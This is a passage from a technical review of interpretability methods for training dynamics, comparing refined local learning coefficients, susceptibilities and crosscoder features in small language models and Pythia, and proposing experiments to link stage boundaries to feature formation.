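In a two-head sorting network without layer normalisation, the combined rank of the matrices that describe the heads fell early, when the network sorted with only 20% accuracy. The LLC fell later, when the heads divided the numbers between them, so it was the better guide to when a working solution became simpler. But Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stages partly by looking at those matrices. They note that a rule based only on peaks and troughs would have missed the stage in which the two heads overlapped.

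### LLCs for one component and one kind of data

A refined LLC is defined in the same way as the ordinary LLC, except that only one component's weights vary, while the rest stay fixed at their checkpoint values, and the loss can be measured on any chosen dataset. Researchers estimate it by running the usual sampler but updating only that component's weights.

Restricting the LLC to one weight at a time is enough to separate all four losses from the earlier example. These are the values at *u* = *v* = 0:

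| Loss | Both weights | *u* alone | *v* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *u*²*v*² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| *u*⁴ + *v*⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For *u*²*v*², each weight has an LLC of zero because the loss stays at zero as long as the other weight is zero. In the table, the LLCs of the parts add up to the LLC of the whole only for the two losses in which the weights act separately.

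In the small language model, refined LLCs came close to identifying what each head does. The refined-LLC paper tracks the refined LLC of each of the 16 heads through training and groups the resulting curves with a standard clustering algorithm. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Among those six, the heads with higher final LLCs had also memorised more sequences.

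The two induction heads ended training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher LLC, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers then removed each head and read the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted. The LLC curves for code also suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other, and a separate test of in-context learning supported that order. The LLC of the whole model doesn't separate the formation of the two heads.

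The same approach led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only simple sequences. From around LM3, the resulting LLCs fell for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for those in the second layer. This suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting the second layer. Further interventions were consistent with this, at least for nested brackets. One first-layer head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it mainly helped with brackets.

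All these labels still came from examples. The researchers removed each head, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked automatically whether they fit familiar patterns such as repeated sequences or closing brackets. They then inspected the examples by hand. The LLC curves showed which heads belonged together and where to look, but not what the heads did.

Labels can sometimes carry over to a new run. The researchers applied the groups from their main run to three other runs, and most heads ended up with others of the same type. One could therefore use labels from one run to make a reasonable guess about a head in another run from its curve alone. The grouping made some mistakes, such as placing a previous-token head with heads that attend to the current token. The usual measures of cluster quality were unhelpful with only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose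 the number of groups by eye.

Changing the data without restricting the weights revealed much less. On encyclopedia articles, children's stories and scientific abstracts, the curve for the whole model kept much the same shape but moved up or down. For some datasets, the fall in LM3 ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. The researchers think this shift probably comes from a change in the sampler settings. If so, the settings alone can move a boundary by about a quarter of a doubling in training steps, which is as large as some of the tolerances considered earlier for matching dates.

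A refined LLC can also change because of changes in earlier layers, as the curvature around components of Pythia-1B did.

### Susceptibilities

Refined LLCs require a researcher to choose a dataset first. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, avoid most of this by measuring how each component responds to each individual token. The per-token susceptibility of component C to a token *y* after context *x* is

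χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the weights of C move. The covariance is over randomly perturbed weights, drawn with the same kind of sampler used to estimate the LLC. A large negative value means that the perturbations of C that most raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility also approximates the rate at which the refined LLC of C changes as the token becomes more common in the data.

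Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as the component supporting the prediction and a positive one as the component suppressing it. But a positive susceptibility can also mean only that a head matters less for this token than it does on average. Suppose a head has a single weight *u*, with its best value at zero. Half of all tokens follow pattern A and have a loss of 2*u*², while the other half follow pattern B and don't depend on the head. The average loss is *u*², so the susceptibility is −Var(*u*²) for A and +Var(*u*²) for B, even though the head has no effect on B.

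Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first component was nearly uniform across the heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined.

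This is a strong result for a method that had no information about which heads formed the circuit. Recognising the component as the induction circuit still required earlier work that had identified those heads. It also required examining examples. Baker and colleagues counted how often six predefined patterns occurred among the tokens with the most extreme values. The third component was also related to closing brackets, but less clearly.

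Susceptibilities can still cancel when they are added up. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares always ran from bottom to top. They measured how its loss responded to changes in the density of occupied squares. Early in training, the total response was negative at low densities, positive at high densities and close to zero near the average of 0.475. When they counted only the loss on squares that had to be occupied for a path to exist, the response was positive at every density. The response from the other squares must therefore have cancelled this positive response near the average density.

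The total mostly reflected how well the model matched the range of densities in its training data, while the restricted version reflected how hard it was to learn about paths. Retraining with different mixtures of densities supported this. Hitchcock and colleagues could separate the two only because they already knew which squares mattered. In a second experiment, on colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign when the model learned to handle collisions, but they had again chosen which physical quantity to track.

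### A structure nobody was looking for

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to look for structure without choosing a target. Each token in the small language model has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it can be treated as a point in 16 dimensions. They plotted these points with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbouring points together, and compared the plots at four checkpoints.

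The induction circuit was visible in how repeated sequences separated from other tokens. At step 9,000 the two were mixed together, but by step 17,500 the repeated sequences had moved to one side. Over the same period, the share of their variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. These changes agree well with LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed.

The drawings also showed that a group of space tokens had separated from the rest by step 9,000, which earlier studies of the model had missed. These were spaces that followed other spaces. By the end of training, they were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues call this group the "spacing fin" and suggest that the model has learned to count spaces.

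This is probably the best evidence that a landscape measure can lead to a description of something new. Nobody had a score for counting spaces, so the hand-built measures Hoogland and colleagues used to interpret their stages could not have found it. Wang and colleagues found broadly similar drawings in three other training runs.

It is less certain that the model counts spaces. A long run of spaces makes another space more likely, so the arrangement might reflect the model's growing confidence rather than a count. Comparing tokens with the same predicted probability but different numbers of preceding spaces could test this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism, and that the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces. UMAP can distort distances, so they rely only on its large-scale patterns.

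### Clusters compared with dictionary features

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between susceptibilities and a sparse dictionary. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, connected each token to its nearest neighbours, and looked for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

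There were 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication were in a different cluster from those marking italics, and opening brackets after function names were in a different cluster from those introducing multiple-choice options. Other clusters combined different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The clusters had an average of 976 tokens each, so together they covered at most 64% of the sample.

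A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled each cluster by describing its examples, and the researchers then checked the descriptions. In most of the 30 random clusters they examined more closely, a single theme covered more than 90% of the examples. Researchers label dictionary features in essentially the same way.

To compare the clusters with features, Gordon and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for three middle layers of Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M. They looked at up to 30 examples from each cluster. A feature matched a cluster if, in at least 80% of these examples, its activation at the relevant token was at least 0.1 and in the top 10% for the surrounding passage.

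| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Clusters with a matching feature | 259 of 510 (50.8%) |
| Features available for matching | 98,304 (32,768 in each of three layers) |
| How often a matched feature was unusually active in other clusters | Under 5% for almost all |

The low rate in other clusters shows that the matches weren't just features that are active everywhere. But many clusters consist of a single token, and a feature that detects that token would match them. Repeating the test on groups of identical tokens, chosen without using susceptibilities, would show how many matches come from such features.

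The comparison also runs in only one direction. Even if every match involved a different feature, the clusters would match less than 0.3% of the available features. Many of the others may be inactive or duplicated, which would make the real overlap larger, but the figure still suggests that a dictionary makes much finer distinctions than the clusters do. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because they assign each token to one cluster, whereas several features are usually active on it. The unmatched half of the clusters could reflect structure that the dictionaries missed or the difference between the two models.

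Replacing the sampler with random noise of equal size in every direction tested how much the loss landscape contributed. The noise still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller and less varied, and the tokens for opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The landscape therefore seems to add detail, but random noise alone produced more than half as many clusters as the sampler did.

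The sampler's settings may limit that contribution. With nβ = 3 and γ = 300, the loss constrains a direction more strongly than the spring only if the loss's curvature in that direction is above 100. The number of clusters fell from 510 in the smallest Pythia model to between 241 and 358 in larger ones, possibly because sampling is harder there. But the original 510 clusters remained fairly coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that they aren't specific to the smallest model.

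### Feature labels under the same test

The argument about naming therefore applies to the LLC of a whole model, but not to every measure based on the loss landscape. Refined LLCs can show which component changed and on what data, and susceptibilities can group tokens that the model handles in similar ways. In both cases, someone still has to read the examples to say what they have in common.

Dictionary features depend on examples in the same way. After the vocabulary swap described earlier, the new model has exactly the same activations on the translated text. A crosscoder fitted to those activations could find the same directions, decoder norms and emergence steps. A feature for closing brackets would become a feature for "dog", and one could detect the change only by looking at the text.

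A convincing description of a feature also doesn't show that the model has learned the feature or uses it. Heap and colleagues obtained similar description scores for trained networks and for networks with random parameters. In the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues fitted with an L1 penalty, the features that looked most exclusive to the chat model were no better than the others at reproducing its behaviour. A label such as "new at step 1,000" could fail in the same way. Researchers need to test it by removing the feature, or adding it to an earlier checkpoint, and checking whether the model's predictions change as the label implies.

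Features have a practical advantage in such tests because each is a direction that researchers can add to the activations or remove from them. A susceptibility cluster is a list of tokens whose pattern of responses is spread over all the heads, so there is no obvious part to remove. A refined LLC does point to a removable part, but a whole head may serve several functions, and other heads may compensate for its loss. The induction heads have passed tests of this kind many times. For the spacing fin, researchers would first have to find which components produce it.

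## Using both methods on one transition

The closest study to a combined analysis is *Crosscoding Through Time*, which Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They used accuracy and activations to find transitions in training, then fitted crosscoders to checkpoints around those transitions to see which features had changed. The crosscoder step would work the same way if the transitions were found with the local learning coefficient (LLC) instead.

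### Checkpoints chosen at transitions

Bayazit and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement. They measured how often each checkpoint gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, and how similar the middle-layer activations were for every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The activations also changed sharply over this period. The researchers used the same two measurements to choose checkpoints for OLMo-1B, which trained for much longer, and for the multilingual BLOOM-1B.

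| Model | Checkpoints chosen (tokens) | Triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | 1B, 4B, 286B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | 4B, 33B, 3T |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | 6B, 55B, 341B |

They fitted a crosscoder with 16,384 features to each triplet and to each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, using 400 million tokens of text.

### Relative indirect effect

Most features in such a crosscoder have nothing to do with agreement. To find the ones that do, Bayazit and colleagues start from the model's preference for the wrong verb:

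m(*x*) = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(correct verb).

The indirect effect of a feature at checkpoint *c*, IE_c, is the rise in m when the feature is set to zero. A positive value means the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. Integrated gradients estimates IE_c from the average slope of m at ten strengths of the feature between zero and its normal value. This covers all features at once, whereas exact ablation needs a separate run for each.

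The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|.

A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because shares are computed from absolute values, they don't show when an effect changes direction. If a feature helps by 0.4 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.4 at the next, its share is 0.5 at both. Reporting the raw effects too is therefore worthwhile.

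To test the measure, they removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the effect at the two checkpoints of a pair. They then correlated this ratio with RelIE and with the feature's relative decoder norm, which is the later checkpoint's share of the two norms. These are the average rank correlations over four kinds of agreement:

| Model and pair | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
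|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 128M and 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B, 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B, 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo-1B, 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B, 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B, 33B and 3T | 0.797 | 0.932 |

RelIE's high correlations are unsurprising because it approximates the same ablation, so the decoder norms are more informative. They did worst on the earliest pair in Pythia-1B, with a correlation of only 0.316 for one kind of agreement. A feature's norm can therefore be a poor guide to when the feature starts to affect the output, especially early in training. This may be partly because the unembedding cannot yet use a feature that already exists. Each correlation also uses only ten features.

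### Features gained and lost

Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical categories. These examples come from their pairwise crosscoders:

| Model and pair | Mostly lost | Mostly gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 1B and 4B | Regular plural nouns for groups of people | Last token of a first name |
| Pythia-1B, 4B and 286B | Regular plural nouns for scientific concepts | Many prepositions and similar words ("by", "from", "due") |
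| BLOOM-1B, 550M and 6B | French nouns related to government | "Who" and "that" in five languages |

Some of these features may not have been lost. In the crosscoder that compares Pythia at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, the feature for groups of people has no effect at 4 billion. But the crosscoder for the next pair of checkpoints contains a feature that is important at 4 billion tokens and responds to regular and irregular plurals for groups of people. The model may have broadened the original feature, or the crosscoder may have represented one feature as two, which its L1 penalty allows.

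Comparing only two checkpoints can also miss a feature that fades and then returns. A feature for "woman" looks specific to the 1-billion-token checkpoint when compared with the 4-billion-token one. In the three-checkpoint comparison, a feature with the same description has shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so it becomes important again later.

### Why transitions need a comparison

Suppose a crosscoder found 500 new features between 1 and 4 billion tokens, or 250 per doubling. That would be a burst if only 50 formed per doubling in the rest of training, but not if 250 formed in every doubling. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints because something seemed to change there, so they have no rate from periods of less change for comparison. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

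The longest interval between Pythia-1B checkpoints, from 4 to 286 billion tokens, covers more than six doublings of the token count. Agreement accuracy was roughly flat throughout, yet many features were important only at the end of the interval. Features therefore keep changing outside the transition, but three or four checkpoints are too few to tell whether they change more slowly then than during it.

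### A design with control windows

The boundary at step 17,000 in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model is a good place to start. It marks the end of LM4, the stage in which the induction heads form, and the rising LLC curve pauses there. Training the model takes only about 6 GPU-hours, so one can repeat it with several seeds and save checkpoints wherever they are needed.

The LLC curves should come first. If the boundary recurs near the same step in most runs, one can fix the windows before looking at any features. These three windows each cover half a doubling:

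| Window | Steps |
|---|---|
| Inside LM4 | 10,100–14,300 |
| Around the boundary | 14,300–20,200 |
| Inside LM5 | 24,500–34,700 |

A control window on each side of the boundary helps to rule out a trend. If feature formation just slows as training goes on, the rate around the boundary will fall between the rates in the two control windows. That slowing alone would not explain a rate below both or above both.

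Taking five checkpoints per window, evenly spaced in log time, gives 14 in total because two windows share an endpoint. Steps 900 and 50,000 would add an early and a late reference point. A single crosscoder should cover all of these checkpoints. Using the same number in each window keeps its dictionary from being biased towards features that appear in a more heavily sampled window.

It would also help to include one checkpoint twice and treat the copies as different checkpoints. Any feature that seems to appear, vanish or rotate between the copies must be an artefact of the fit.

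For anyone using Pythia instead, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* places the Pythia-1B defect at step 116,000. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a corrupted set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints by computing a content hash, a short fingerprint, for each file. Matching hashes reveal duplicates, but a damaged file can have a unique hash, so comparing the loss at neighbouring checkpoints is also worthwhile.

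### Counting, ranking and labelling

With ρ as a feature's decoder norm divided by its maximum, the counts for each window are:

- **Births:** features whose ρ rises above a threshold and stays there at the next checkpoint.
- **Losses:** features whose ρ falls below the threshold and stays there at the next checkpoint.
- **Rotations:** features whose direction turns by more than a stated angle between neighbouring checkpoints.

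A feature should count as rotated only if it is above the threshold at both checkpoints and turns by a larger angle than nearly all features do between the two copies of the repeated checkpoint. The circular-shift test described earlier can then be applied to the number of births, losses and rotations per doubling, provided that the crosscoder also covers the gaps between windows. But with only these three windows, repeating the comparison across seeds is the better check.

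A separate step should rank the features by their effect on the model. RelIE is suitable for this, but m should be the loss over the training data instead of a preference between two verbs, because the LLC depends on that loss. A test by He and colleagues is a useful template for checking the ranking. They chose eight features of the unembedding using half of their agreement prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing the eight lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while accuracy was 93% after removing random features of similar strength and activity.

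Ranking matters because a model can contain information long before that information has a measurable effect on its output. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each, starting at step 1,000. A linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in all 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. But in 43 of them, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction. It made the answer worse in four and helped in one. These results show why a feature's birth alone isn't evidence that the feature matters. The models may still have used the information, since the best direction for a probe need not be the one that later layers use.

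Features should be labeled last. Bayazit and colleagues hid the RelIE values from the people who described their features. Hiding the windows as well would keep expectations about a stage from influencing the descriptions.

### What limits the cost

For the small model, estimating the LLC takes by far the most compute. At 200 GPU-hours per curve, five seeds would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 30 for all the training. Estimating the LLC only around the chosen windows would take less, but one run would still need a full curve to find the boundaries.

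The crosscoder also needs a lot of compute in larger models. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints from a one-billion-parameter model and 12 hours for a triplet. Ge and colleagues report that compute grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so 17 checkpoints would take roughly 50 to 100 hours. With 16,384 features, that crosscoder would have about 1.1 billion parameters, slightly more than Pythia-1B.

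Training new seeds takes even more compute. A full Pythia-1B run takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or around 4,000 hours on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Testing the turning point near step 1,000 requires only the first 4,000 steps, or about 110 hours per seed. New runs could also save checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no public ones.

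### Four possible outcomes

A burst of feature births matches a boundary if it falls within the stage that ends there, not at the boundary itself. In the design above, a match would be many births during LM4 and few around step 17,000, where LM4 ends.

| Result | What it could mean | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with a burst | New features changed the LLC, or something else drove both | Change the data for those features |
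| Boundary without a burst | Weights collapsed, attention changed, or features formed in another layer | Measure weights and attention patterns; fit other layers |
| Burst without a boundary | The features had little effect on the loss, their effects on the LLC cancelled, or the burst is an artefact | Rank the features; estimate refined LLCs; inspect the repeated checkpoint |
| Neither | Little changed, or both methods missed it | Test both methods on a known event in the same run |

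When a boundary and a burst match, the new features should also account for part of the fall in loss. Removing them at the end of the stage should raise the loss towards its level at the start. If the loss barely changes, the burst may have little to do with the boundary.

If a stage boundary has no burst of feature births, the numbers of lost and rotated features can help narrow down the cause. Many lost features would suggest that the model became simpler, as the regression model seemed to when its layer-normalisation weights collapsed. If many features rotated instead, that would suggest that existing features were rearranged, as may have happened in the toy model of superposition. If births, losses and rotations all stay flat, the change is probably one the crosscoder can't represent, such as a change in attention patterns alone.

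The LLC curve could easily stay smooth while a few hundred features with small effects form, so a burst of feature formation without a stage boundary would be weaker evidence against the LLC than it first appears.

If neither method finds a change, that is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because the small model clearly kept learning in LM5 without any known structural change. The evidence would be stronger if the same crosscoder and sampler settings had clearly detected the induction circuit in LM4.

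### From coincidence to cause

Even a close match could come from a shared cause, such as the learning-rate schedule. A stronger test is to change the training data for one family of features and see whether the boundary moves. For induction, one could reduce the weight of repeated sequences in the training loss and retrain with the same seeds. If the circuit's formation determines the boundary at step 17,000, the boundary should come later or disappear. Induction features should also form later, while unrelated features should form at about the usual time.

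Reducing the weight of any large group of tokens could slow training, so this test needs a control run that does the same to unrelated tokens with a similar total loss. The LLC depends on the evaluation data as well as the parameters, so all the runs need the same evaluation data.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, carried out the training part of this experiment on the same small language model. They use susceptibilities to choose data that should produce a desired structure. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change d*h* in the weights of the training examples changes a set of structural measurements μ by

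dμ = χ d*h*.

To produce a chosen change in μ, they invert the relation:

d*h* = χ⁺ dμ_target.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. For the induction circuit, this amounts to changing each token's weight according to its position along the second principal component of the susceptibilities. Tokens with strongly negative values on this component mostly continue repeated sequences. Wang and Murfet set the weight of these tokens to 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

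| Weight | Effect on induction heads | Variance along the second component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly; often three | 2.16% |

This is good evidence that data can control when a circuit forms. The acceleration is more informative than the suppression, because induction heads probably wouldn't form without any training signal from repeated sequences, however one selected the tokens. The intervention wasn't perfectly selective, since setting the weight to zero also changed the model's susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

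It is unknown whether the stage boundary moved, because Wang and Murfet did not report LLC curves for these models. The existing runs may also be too short to show a delayed boundary, since they stopped at around step 20,000, soon after the usual one. The runs also reused about 4,000 steps' worth of data several times, which could shift the boundaries even in the baseline.

Another of their experiments may suit a boundary test better. They retrained the model on text in which each closing curly bracket had a 50% chance of being replaced by a run of 1 to 50 such brackets. The retrained model developed a new group of tokens, ordered by how many brackets came before them, much like the "spacing fin" described earlier. Its loss curve on the original text was nearly identical to the original model's, so the edit seems to have added this structure without changing much else. Measuring the LLC on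 text with long runs of brackets could show whether a boundary appears as the structure forms.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet also used data to influence which of two algorithms a network learned. The task was to decide whether a string of round brackets was correctly nested. They left out of the training data any strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. On the excluded strings, a network scores close to 1 if it checks the nesting and close to 0 if it counts brackets.

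If two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian account predicts that the network will learn the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other and tend to have too many closing brackets early on. Wang and Murfet added many more strings of each kind to a separate copy of the training data, then trained 100 networks on each version.

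| Training data | Intended effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned to count when there were more almost-nested strings, and more networks than before learned to check nesting when there were more almost-equal strings. In both cases, more networks learned the solution whose relative LLC had fallen, as the Bayesian account predicts.

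The almost-equal data, however, was supposed to make counting more complex but made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes small changes. With only two altered datasets, the overall effect could also have gone in the correct direction partly by luck. Replacing the same number of strings at random would show how much of the effect depends on choosing them by susceptibility. The experiment also concerns which solution a network ends up with, not when a stage begins or ends.

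Choosing data with susceptibilities takes a lot of compute. Calculating enough of them for the induction experiment took the equivalent of about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. A boundary test could avoid most of this by selecting repeated token pairs with a simple rule. The largest remaining computation would be the full LLC curves for 16 retrained models, at about 3,200 GPU-hours.
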